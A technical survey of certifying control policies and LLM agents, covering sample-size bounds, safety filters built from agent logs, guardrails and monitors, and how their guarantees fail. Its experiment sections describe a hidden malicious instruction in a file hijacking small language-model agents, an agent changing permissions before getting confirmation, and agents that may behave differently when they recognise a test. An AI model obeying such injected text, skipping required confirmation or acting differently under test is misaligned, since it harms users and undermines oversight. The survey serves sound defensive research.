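If a policy's failure probability is above ε, the chance that it completes N independent runs without a failure is below (1 − ε)^N. The engineer chooses N so that this is at most β:

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which is true when N ≥ ln(1/β) / ε

If all N runs are then clean, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − β that the failure probability is at most ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is about 3, so the test needs about 3/ε runs. That is about 3,000 clean runs for a failure rate of one in a thousand and about 3 million for one in a million. If each run takes a minute, the first test takes two days and the second almost six years. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the 3,000 runs to about 6,900.

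A small test gives only a very rough estimate of a policy's success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which has language models design training tasks for robots, runs ten trials per task. When all ten succeed, it gives a 95% interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate.

A policy is also likely to pass only if its true failure rate is far below the tolerance. With a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the tolerance of 0.1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

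### When some runs fail

A test can allow failures if it is longer. After k failures in N runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is the value of p that solves

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) = β, summed over i = 0, …, k

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate is p. The resulting bound on p is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, and for k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure rule. To show a rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, a test needs about 4,740 runs if one fails and about 17,000 if ten fail. The policy with a true rate of 0.05% would pass the longer test 76% of the time.

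*CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to decide whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning is ready to deploy. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) considers it looser than necessary for robot tests, where every run is expensive. But according to *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023), only methods that add their own randomness can improve on the one-sided version.

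Many papers on neural controllers use Hoeffding's inequality instead. With confidence 1 − β, it gives

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

This is easy to compute, and it also works for scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a run spent within limits. For rare yes-or-no failures it is very wasteful, because its margin has to be wide enough for a policy that fails half the time, whose results vary the most. The table shows how many clean runs each method needs at 95% confidence:

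| Failure rate to certify | Exact binomial | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

*COIN* (2025), a method for deciding which of a language model's answers to accept, provides both bounds.

### Imitating a robust controller

A neural network can imitate an MPC controller and compute its actions much faster, but the controller's guarantees don't automatically carry over. In a review, Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, note that they are lost unless the method is designed to keep them. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, found a way to keep them by treating the network's errors as disturbances. If the cart's network pushes 0.02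 too far, the effect is the same as that of a bump of 0.02, and robust MPC can plan for bumps up to a known size. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a bound η on the error in each action.
2. Design a robust MPC controller that stays within its limits even if every action is off by up to η.
3. Solve the planning problem from many states, and train a network to reproduce the resulting actions.
4. Let the network control simulated runs from random starting states. At every step, also compute the action that the MPC controller would have chosen.
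5. Count a run as a success only if the two actions never differ by more than η, and compute a lower bound on the success rate.

Each run continues until the system reaches the terminal set, where the simple fixed rule takes over, so a finite test can support a guarantee with no time limit. The test is stricter than necessary because a run with one excessive error counts as a failure even if the system stays safe.

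Hertneck and colleagues tried this on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. The controller had to hold the reactor at an unstable operating point by adjusting the flow of coolant, which could range from 0 to 2. The error bound η was 0.0051. They trained a small network on 1.6 million solved planning problems, and it stayed within the error bound in 99.87% of 34,980 test runs. At 99% confidence, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces ln(1/β) with ln(2/β), has a margin of 0.87 percentage points. This guarantees, at that confidence, that the reactor is stable and within its limits on at least 99% of runs. The network needed 3 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC controller. The whole procedure, including generating the training data, took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC.

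Most of the test runs were unnecessary. About 45 runs failed in total, and from these data the exact binomial bound gives a failure rate of at most 0.18% instead of 1%. A test of 838 runs that allows two failures would have been enough to certify 1%, and a network this accurate would pass it about 90% of the time.

The procedure also doesn't correct for repeated checks. If the bound doesn't hold after a certain number of runs, the engineer adds more runs and checks again, and each check is another chance to pass by luck. In this case, the slack in Hoeffding's inequality makes up for the missing correction. Even if Hertneck and colleagues had checked after every run and divided β equally among all 34,980 checks, the exact bound would be only about 0.25%.

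### The method on a power tool

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to a tool that tightens bolts with up to 40 hammer blows per second. The controller has to choose the motor torque every millisecond, but solving the planning problem took 116 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor. A network trained on 1.5 million examples took 0.24 milliseconds.

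The researchers counted a simulated run as a success if the network's outputs never differed from the MPC controller's by more than 2% of their range. The network succeeded on 97.99% of 35,000 runs. With 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a true success rate of at least 97.12%, just above the researchers' target of 97%. The exact binomial bound would be about 97.8%.

This certificate covers only how well the network imitates the MPC controller. That controller has soft constraints and no margin for errors in its actions, so there is no proof that accurate imitation ensures safety. In a simulation of 40 consecutive blows, both the MPC controller and the network kept the hammer within its permitted range, while an ordinary speed controller repeatedly let it leave that range.

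The network also ran on a real wrench. The angle between the hammer and the motor shaft at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2. Benazet and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the simulator and the tool. The hammer stayed within its range, but it also did so under the speed controller in this test, because the bolt offered only moderate resistance.

### Covering every state instead

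Random testing leaves some states untested. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistical test with a calculation. If neither the MPC controller nor the network changes its action too quickly from one state to the next, then

error at a state ≤ training error + (L₁ + L₂) × distance to the nearest training state

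where L₁ and L₂ are the largest rates of change of the controller and the network. Enough training states, placed densely enough, keep the error below η everywhere.

For a simulated reactor with four state variables, this took 6.4 million training states. Halving the distance between neighboring states in four dimensions takes 16 times as many, and each additional state variable multiplies the number again. The number of samples needed for a statistical test depends only on the tolerance and the confidence.

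Alsmeier and colleagues enforced a limit on L₂ during training, but the calculation also relies on their estimate of L₁ from 10,000 sampled states, and the controller could change faster at other states. The controller can also switch abruptly between two kinds of plan, and then a nearby training state helps only if it lies on the same side of the switch. In 100 simulated runs, the network's largest error was less than a fiftieth of the permitted error.

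### What the certificate covers

A test certifies an average over the starting states and disturbances it sampled. Hertneck and colleagues drew the reactor's starting states uniformly from all those for which the MPC problem has a solution. The simulation has no other randomness, so each starting state either always passes or always fails. If the failures come from one small region, a plant that always restarts there could fail every time, even though the certificate is correct.

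A certificate from simulated runs also applies only to the simulator. If the simulator leaves something out, the real failure rate can be higher, and more simulated runs won't fix that. Testing on the real system avoids this problem, but then all 3,000 runs needed to certify a failure rate of one in a thousand must be done on that system. The policy must also behave the same in use as it did in the test, which isn't certain for an agent that can recognize a test.

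A test result can sometimes still bound the failure probability after the environment changes. If no condition becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the failure probability can grow at most c-fold, so for c = 5 a certified bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. The test gives no bound for conditions that never occurred in the test distribution.

Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, examined such changes for a simulated kite that tows a boat and must stay at least 100 metres up. They certified a neural controller using random wind speeds, starting positions and kite properties drawn from uniform distributions, then repeated the test with three other distributions, two of which included values outside the original range. The controller failed on 3 of 1,388 runs in the original test and on 1, 1 and 3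 in the others. The certificate would have held under each of these three changes, but this doesn't show that it would hold under others.

### Choosing among candidates on the same test runs

The calculations so far assume that the engineer tests one policy. Suppose instead that a team has many candidates, all with a failure rate just above 0.1%, and tests them on the same 2,995 starting states and disturbances. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing with no failures. If the candidates fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one of M candidates passes is 1 − 0.95^M.

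By Boole's inequality, the team can restore the 95% confidence by testing each candidate at a stricter level, β/M. This works whether or not the candidates fail on the same runs:

| Candidates | Chance that a bad one passes, uncorrected | Clean runs needed with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 10 | 40% | 5,296 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 7,598 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 9,899 |

The correction adds few test runs because the number required grows only with the logarithm of M. Without it, even candidates with failure rates well above the tolerance can pass. If every candidate has a failure rate of 0.2%, twice the tolerance, a single candidate has a 0.25% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 22%.

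Karg and colleagues used this correction to choose how much extra height to build into the kite's controller. They trained four networks to imitate MPC controllers with different margins above the 100-metre limit. With a tolerance of 2% and a β of one in a million, their formula required 1,388 runs of 60 seconds and allowed three failures. Testing a single network would have required 1,296 runs.

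| Extra margin | Runs below 100 m | Average pull on the boat | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 728 | 227.5 kN | No |
| 2 m | 8 | 226.0 kN | No |
| 4 m | 3 | 224.2 kN | Yes |
| 6 m | 1 | 222.2 kN | Yes |

They chose the 4-metre margin, which gives a stronger pull than the 6-metre one. The correction covers all four networks at once, so they could compare the results before choosing. A test that allowed no failures would have rejected all four networks on the same runs.

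### Learning from the test

Dividing β by the number of candidates isn't enough if developers use the test results to build the next candidate. Suppose a policy fails on 1% of runs, so about 30 of 2,995 test runs fail. The developers study the logs and add a special rule for each of those situations. The policy now passes every test run and appears to meet a tolerance of 0.1%, but it still fails on about 1% of new runs.

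*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) points out that the simple correction fails here because each model depends on the results of the previous one. Dividing β by the maximum number of attempts is still valid, however, if the developers learn only whether each candidate passed and stop at the first one that does. Every new candidate then follows the same message, that the previous one failed, so the test results can't influence what the developers build.

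*Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) describes a procedure that reuses data even more directly. It trains a policy on a set of starting states, tests it from the same states, and if the test fails, draws more states and repeats both steps. Hoeffding's inequality requires the test runs to be independent of the policy, and this reuse makes them dependent on it. The score also averages two results, whether the system is stable and whether it stays within its limits. A policy that is always stable but stays within its limits on only 98% of runs would score 99%, although the theorem presents the bound as the probability that both are true. Testing from fresh starting states and counting a run as a success only if it meets both conditions would fix these problems.

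The simplest remedy is to test every candidate on fresh runs, but ten candidates at a tolerance of 0.1% would need 5,296 runs each, or about 53,000 in total. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to reuse one test set safely. The method uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single test case can influence the answers that the developers see.

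The number of attempts is often unknown in advance. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) studies procedures that test each new candidate on a somewhat larger set than the last. One way to do this is to give attempt k the share β/(k(k + 1)). The shares are a half of β, then a sixth, a twelfth and so on, and they never add up to more than β. At a tolerance of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the first attempt then needs 3,688 clean runs, the tenth 7,693 and the hundredth 12,210.

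### Recertifying after retraining

Retraining produces a new policy, so the old certificate doesn't apply to it, even if only a few weights have changed. A language-model agent's system prompt and harness are part of its policy, so the certificate also stops applying when either one changes.

The old test can still help if the two versions rarely behave differently. When both start from the same state and meet the same disturbances, the new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if their actions differ at some point in the run. Therefore

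P( new version fails ) ≤ P( old version fails ) + P( the two versions act differently during a run )

Estimating the last term takes as many runs as testing the new version directly. The comparison saves effort only when seeing that two runs differ is easier than judging whether one of them failed, for example when an expert has to review each outcome.

A team that retrains on a schedule can also save its test conditions and replay them for each version. With 7,598 saved conditions, it can certify up to 100 versions at a tolerance of 0.1% and an overall confidence of 95%, as long as no version fails and nobody uses the test results in training. It also has to replace the saved conditions when operating conditions change. A policy that keeps learning while in use would need a new test after every update.

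## Filtering the actions of an untrusted policy

A test certifies only one version of a policy, so each new version needs a new test. A safety filter instead checks each action before the system carries it out, and replaces or blocks those that could lead to a constraint violation. The guarantee depends on the filter and its model of the system, so it can hold even if nobody understands how the policy chooses its actions.

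### Keeping a way out

A filter has to check for violations beyond the next step. Suppose the cart has momentum and there are no bumps. At each step the cart can change its speed by at most 0.1, and it then moves a distance equal to its new speed. It is at 0.6 with a speed of 0.2. The policy proposes speeding up to 0.3, which would take the cart to 0.9, still short of the wall at 1. But from there the cart could slow down only to 0.2, which would take it past the wall to 1.1.

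Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a predictive safety filter that catches such cases. When the policy proposes an action u_L, the filter solves an MPC problem with an unusual objective:

minimize ‖u_L − u(0)‖ over all plans u(0), …, u(N−1)

The plan must respect the limits at every step and end in a terminal set, which for the cart could be standing still anywhere short of the wall. The filter carries out u(0). If a safe plan can start with the proposed action, the distance is zero and the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter carries out the nearest action that can start a safe plan. It lets the cart speed up only to 0.233, so that the cart can then slow to 0.133 and 0.033 and stop just at the wall.

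The rest of the plan serves as a backup. If the filter later finds no full-length plan, it looks for one that is a step shorter. With an exact model, such a plan always exists because the remainder of the last plan still works. The filter can keep shortening the plan in this way until the system reaches the terminal set.

A filter is usually easier to build than a good policy. In a car, for example, the filter only has to be able to stop the car safely, and the policy can handle comfort, routes and travel time. The filter can also check a human driver's actions.

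### Errors in the filter's model

The filter's model may be learned from data. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits a little more at each step of the plan, and keep the plan in regions where the model's error bound is small. They prove that any choice of tightening works if the error bound is small enough. If the filter finds a plan at the start, the probability that the system always stays within its limits is at least the probability that the error bound is correct.

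They assume that the real system has no random disturbances, so the probability describes confidence in the model. The theorem also requires a sufficiently small error but doesn't give a threshold for it. In their example, they chose the tightening by simulation.

That example was a simulated pendulum that had to swing to the top without going more than 5 degrees past it. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and accepted an action only if the pendulum could still return to the bottom. The tightening moved each limit 38% closer to zero by the end of a plan. A policy that learned by trial and error reached the top after eight attempts without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as its model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

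Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues extended the filter to random and even unbounded disturbances in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) by planning from a nominal state, as in indirect feedback. They prove that the chance constraint holds at each step for every sequence of proposed actions, including deliberately bad ones. Their proof requires the model's error to stay within a known set for all states and actions. A linear model with a slightly wrong slope violates this condition far from the data, so they assume the error is bounded outside some large region.

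This filter also has the weakness of indirect feedback, which let the cart take a 28% risk of a crash after a bad bump. In MPC, the cost function can counteract this, but the filter's only objective is to stay close to the policy's proposed action, so a reckless policy can use the whole risk allowance.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

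A filter can also switch to a fixed backup controller instead of looking for the nearest acceptable action. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* when their learned model predicts too low a chance of returning to a known safe region. They divide the total tolerance among the steps using Boole's inequality. Their proof assumes nothing about the neural policy, but it takes the backup controller and the safe region as given. With a total tolerance of 1% over 1,000 steps, each step's tolerance would be 0.001%. The predictions rely on moment matching, so checking whether a step meets such a small tolerance depends on the tail of an approximate Gaussian.

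### A certificate from an agent's logs

An agent that calls tools has no equations of motion from which a filter could plan, but it does have logs. Baheri and Wei use these to build a filter in the form of a table. For each combination of yes-or-no facts about the environment, the table lists the types of tool call that the agent may make. One type, HALT, ends the run and hands control to a human, and the filter always permits it. The goal is to keep the probability of irreversible harm within T calls at or below ε. The method has six steps:

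1. Choose the facts and the types of tool call.
2. For each combination of facts and each type of call, list every combination of facts that could result.
3. Before looking at the logs, decide how many recorded outcomes n₀ to use for each such pair.
4. Count the first n₀ outcomes, and form a set of all the probability distributions that are close enough to the observed shares.
5. Compute the worst-case risk of harm from the starting state.
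6. If it exceeds ε, forbid one type of call in one state and return to step 5.

Step 3 is necessary because an agent's earlier results influence what it does next. If an agent repeats a call until it succeeds, for example, the number of recorded attempts depends on their outcomes. Fixing n₀ in advance removes this dependence. If the logs contain too few outcomes for a pair, the method assumes only that one of the listed outcomes will occur.

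In step 4, a distribution belongs to the set if its probabilities differ from the observed shares by at most r in total, where

r = √( (2/n₀) ln( (2^k − 2) R / β ) )

Here k is the number of possible outcomes and R is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome. With confidence 1 − β, all the sets contain their true distributions.

Step 5 works backwards from the end of the task. Let V_j(s) be the worst-case probability of harm within j more calls from state s. It is always 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 if the agent has halted. In every other state, V_0(s) is 0 and

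V_j(s) = max over permitted calls a, max over q in the set for (s, a), of Σ q(s′) V_{j−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The first maximum assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous permitted call. The second assumes the most dangerous distribution that the logs don't rule out. No agent can do worse than this, even if it reads the whole transcript, changes its behaviour halfway or follows an attacker's instructions. Therefore

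P( every agent behind the filter has a risk of at most ε ) ≥ 1 − β

The developers can replace the language model without recomputing anything. They can also use the same logs both to choose the filter and to certify it, because the sets hold for all pairs at once, no matter which calls the filter forbids.

### One step of the calculation

Suppose an agent can edit a shared file, and the edit has three possible outcomes. If the edit succeeds, the worst-case risk afterward is 0%. If the file is locked, the risk is 2%. If the edit destroys a colleague's work, that counts as harm, so the risk is 100%. Of the first 2,000 recorded edits, 1,900 succeeded, 100 were blocked by a lock, and none did harm.

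With 20 pairs and β = 5%, the formula gives r = 0.088. Moving probability from one outcome to another changes two shares, so the worst distribution can move half of r, or 4.4%, from success to harm. The risk of the edit is then

0.906 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.044 × 1 = 0.045

Treating the observed shares as exact would give 0.1%. If the agent can also read the file (worst-case risk 0.5%) or halt (risk 0), the value of the state is the largest of the three risks, which is the edit's 4.5%. Forbidding the edit lowers the value to 0.5%.

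The worst-case risk depends heavily on which outcomes are listed as possible. If the engineer knew that an edit could never destroy anything, the edit's worst-case risk would fall from 4.5% to 0.2%, because the worst distribution could only move probability from success to a lock. But the certificate would be invalid if the list left out an outcome that can happen.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the confidence sets are also loose for rare events. After 2,000 edits without harm, they limit the probability of harm from an edit to 4.4%, while the exact binomial bound, corrected for 20 pairs, would limit it to 0.3%. Reducing that part of the risk to 0.1% would take about 3.9 million recorded edits with the confidence sets and about 6,000 with the binomial bound.

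### Tests on a grid and in a sandbox

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one within 16 moves without entering a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. With a tolerance of 10% and logs of 12,000 episodes, the filter's certificate was 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%, and an agent that tried to cause harm entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs.

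They also built new filters from 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes. The true risk never exceeded either the certificate or the tolerance.

In the first test, the filter blocked 50.5% of state-action pairs. It would have blocked 25.5% if the method could have used every recorded outcome instead of only the first n₀.

The second environment was a simulated file system. The agent had to make a change in a protected directory after getting confirmation. The logs contained 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous, so they included no examples of harm. Baheri and Wei compared five filters built from these logs:

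| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with a malicious agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed shares taken as exact (plug-in) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks behind each filter. The plug-in filter assigned dangerous calls a zero probability of harm because the logs contained none of them. Its certificate was therefore perfect, even though a malicious agent did harm in all 200 repetitions of the experiment. Baheri and Wei's method treats a call that the logs don't cover as if its worst possible outcome were certain, so their filter forbade the dangerous calls even though the logs contained no accidents.

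Its own certificate of 0% depends more on the lists of possible outcomes than on the counts. With 4,000 outcomes per pair, a single permitted call that could lead directly to harm would raise the certified figure by about 3 percentage points.

They then put seven agents behind the same filter. One was the scripted agent, and the other six came from running three small Qwen2.5 language models from 2024 at two randomness settings each. Each agent ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a hidden malicious instruction. If an agent proposed a forbidden call, the filter blocked it and prompted the agent again, halting the run at the fourth block in a row.

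Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the seven agents. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe episodes with the filter is therefore 2% for each agent and 0.29% for the average over all seven.

Without the filter, the attack on the largest model at the lower randomness setting succeeded in 31 of the 39 episodes. The filter blocked the 39 malicious calls, and the model completed 55.3% of its tasks, the same as without it. At the same setting, the filter raised the middle-sized model's completion rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the filter blocked the change, it went back for the confirmation. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the run ended, so it did no harm but never finished a task.

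### What the certificate assumes

The main assumption, called the Markov assumption, is that the chosen facts and the current call determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of the rest of the history. It fails if the list of facts leaves out a relevant one. Suppose a write does harm only if the user hasn't confirmed it, but the list doesn't record confirmation. The logs can then mix safe and dangerous writes without distinguishing them. If the logged agent always asked for confirmation first, the logs contain only safe writes, but a new agent that doesn't ask does harm with every write.

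Baheri and Wei test the assumption by checking whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. With the full list of facts, they found no such dependence in any of the 15 testable pairs in the file system. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, they found it in 4 of the 7 testable pairs. The test can therefore show that a list of facts is insufficient, but passing doesn't prove the list sufficient, because the test can't examine calls missing from the logs and can miss effects of events further back.

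The test also misses small effects. If the history can change the outcome probabilities by up to η in total, the certificate may have to rise by up to Tη/2 over T calls. The largest difference in the file-system test was 0.08, which looks like noise because randomly shuffling the data often produced larger differences. But if it were real, the certificate might have to rise by up to about 40 percentage points over ten calls. Keeping that increase within one point would require η to be at most 0.002, which is far too small for this test to detect.

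An engineer who adds facts after seeing the test results needs separate logs for the certificate. Adding facts also makes the table grow quickly, since 20 yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations.

The guarantee for every agent requires the environment to respond to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it. This assumption is reasonable for deleting a given file but much less so for "write a file", because a capable model could write a harmful program where the logged agent wrote only harmless text. The types of call must therefore distinguish every argument that affects safety. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where a human approves one model's requests more readily because they trust it more.

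Finally, the method assumes that halting is always possible and safe. This assumption guarantees that the search for a filter succeeds, since a filter that permits only HALT has no risk. But an agent that halts halfway through transferring data between two systems may leave both unusable.

### When stopping causes the accident

A car at high speed can't avoid an obstacle by refusing to act. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a guardrail that both detects danger and takes over. It uses a margin that turns negative when the system fails, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For each state z, it learns the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it does its best from then on:

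V(z) = max over actions of min{ margin after the action, V(next state) }

A negative value means failure is unavoidable. The guardrail lets an agent's action through if the value after that action is positive, and otherwise substitutes its own best action. This is the same idea as a backup plan, but a language model with a billion parameters estimates the value from a text description of the situation. The model learns by trial and error in a simulator, so the result has no guarantee.

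In a driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues compared the guardrail's own driving with that of general language models, which date from 2025 or earlier:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Text-based guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

When used as a monitor, the text-based guardrail correctly identified 99% of the actions it could recover from but only 56% of those it could not, so it overestimated its ability to rescue the car.

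The researchers also trained a monitor that predicts only whether the next action will cause a crash, and used it to stop the agent. This produced the fewest failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. The car reached its goal no more often than without a monitor. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor's warnings came too late. A one-step check fails in the same way with the cart when it accepts a speed of 0.3.

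Recovery is harder when the guardrail can only give advice. In another simulation, a language model played a human driver, and warnings from the guardrail reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. In a shopping task, the guardrail and GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, each kept the total within budget from seven of eight starting carts.

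Pandya and colleagues note that the method needs a simulator that shows the true consequences of actions. Such simulators exist for driving, but building one for an agent that handles a company's email is hard.

### Stopping early or asking again

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability of staying safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. Like Baheri and Wei's filter, it reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another, and adds one to the count of every transition that is possible in principle so that unseen transitions keep some probability. These counts describe the agent and its environment together, so a new model would require new data, whereas Baheri and Wei's certificate separates the environment from the agent.

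They tested the monitor on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. When the monitor saw a risk, it either ended the run or gave the model a warning and let it choose again:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
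| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and ask again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the robot prevented most unsafe runs, but 87% of runs ended with neither harm nor a completed task. Warnings kept the robot far more useful than stopping did, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs.

The thresholds are not chance-constraint tolerances. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculated that estimating the probabilities to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the application and the kind of guarantee. In driving simulations, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, and the monitor warned between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before a violation. At 0.5 it raised an alarm in 75% of safe runs, and at 0.7 in all of them.

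A warning helps only if the model acts on it. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a filter that can either add its verdict to the text the agent reads or set the probability of unsafe commands to zero as the model writes its next command. Small models may have trouble following the written feedback. Blocking commands during writing avoids this problem, but the model writes a tool's name before its arguments, so the filter can block the name only if every possible use of that tool is unsafe.

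### Where prediction fails to improve decisions

Other guardrails use a language model to predict the consequences of each action. *SafeMCP* (2026), for example, hides tools it predicts will lead to irreversible harm and blocks any remaining call it predicts to be unsafe. Such systems can fail because the prediction is wrong or because it doesn't lead to a better decision. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) examines prediction and decision-making separately.

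The experiments compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction as advice, and agents behind a gate that blocked actions with predicted risks and requested a new proposal. In the main tests, the same model made the predictions and chose the actions. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 on office-style digital tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent followed rules about tools, data and information flow.

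| Model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Advice lowered the safety score of two models. The gate raised it for all four, though it used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as running without prediction. On simulated household tasks, the gate used 3.2 times as many tokens. It raised the share of runs that achieved the goal and passed the safety checks from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it by between 0.6 and 7.1 percentage points for the other three models.

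When predictions were only advice, much of the problem lay in the agents' decisions. On the digital tasks, agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their planned action afterwards, but the recorded rate of changes from an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20%, and zero for GPT-5.6-Terra. In one case, an agent took a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further.

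The predictions were also unreliable. Several models missed many more risky actions when they had to predict more than one step ahead. Their overall accuracy hid this because most actions were safe. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time.

To test whether agents used the content of the predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback that Qwen3.5-27B received from the gate. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered completion by 10.5 points. The gate still had the original risk judgements, so the result suggests that its safety benefit came mainly from blocking actions, while the explanations helped the agent finish its work. When the researchers reversed the judgements too, completion fell to 13.7 and the safety score rose to 90.1, since an agent that gets almost nothing done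 has few opportunities to break a rule.

A final test replaced the prediction with a trial run of each action in a copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the learned predictions, and violations still occurred later in the task. The trial run showed each action's immediate effect, but not whether the agent could still finish safely afterwards. A predictive safety filter checks this by requiring a backup plan.

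## Adding up risk over an agent's steps, retries and copies

Suppose an engineer limits the risk of each step an agent takes to 1%. The agent may take a hundred steps in one task, retry when it fails, and run as thousands of copies. The total risk then depends on how failures at different steps, attempts and copies are related, which a test of one step doesn't measure.

### The sum and the product

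If step k fails on at most a share α(k) of all runs, then by Boole's inequality the chance that any step fails is at most the sum α(1) + … + α(K). This bound requires only marginal guarantees, which count a step's failures over all runs, whatever happened earlier. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, contrasts them with conditional guarantees, which limit a step's failure rate among the runs where every earlier step succeeded. To finish without a failure, a run has to pass step 1, then pass step 2 given that it passed step 1, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives

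P( any step fails ) ≤ 1 − (1 − α(1)) × … × (1 − α(K))

For ten steps with a 1% risk each, the sum of the risks is 10% and the product bound is 9.6%. For a hundred such steps, the sum reaches 100%, which makes it useless as a bound, while the product bound is 63%.

Marginal guarantees on each step don't justify multiplying the steps' success probabilities. If step 1 fails on 10% of runs and step 2 fails on a different 10%, the agent fails on 20% of runs, but the product bound gives 19%. The 10% limit doesn't hold conditionally here, because step 2 fails on about 11% of the runs that pass step 1.

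An engineer can estimate a conditional rate by testing each step only on runs that passed the earlier ones. Testing on handwritten ideal inputs works only if they resemble what the earlier steps produce. Another option is a bound that holds in every state the agent might reach. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) applies this to conversations. It sorts conversation states into groups, bounds the chance of an unsafe turn in every state of a group, and multiplies the bounds over the turns. Each bound has to cover the worst state in its group, so the result is more cautious than one based on averages.

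### Auditing the whole pipeline

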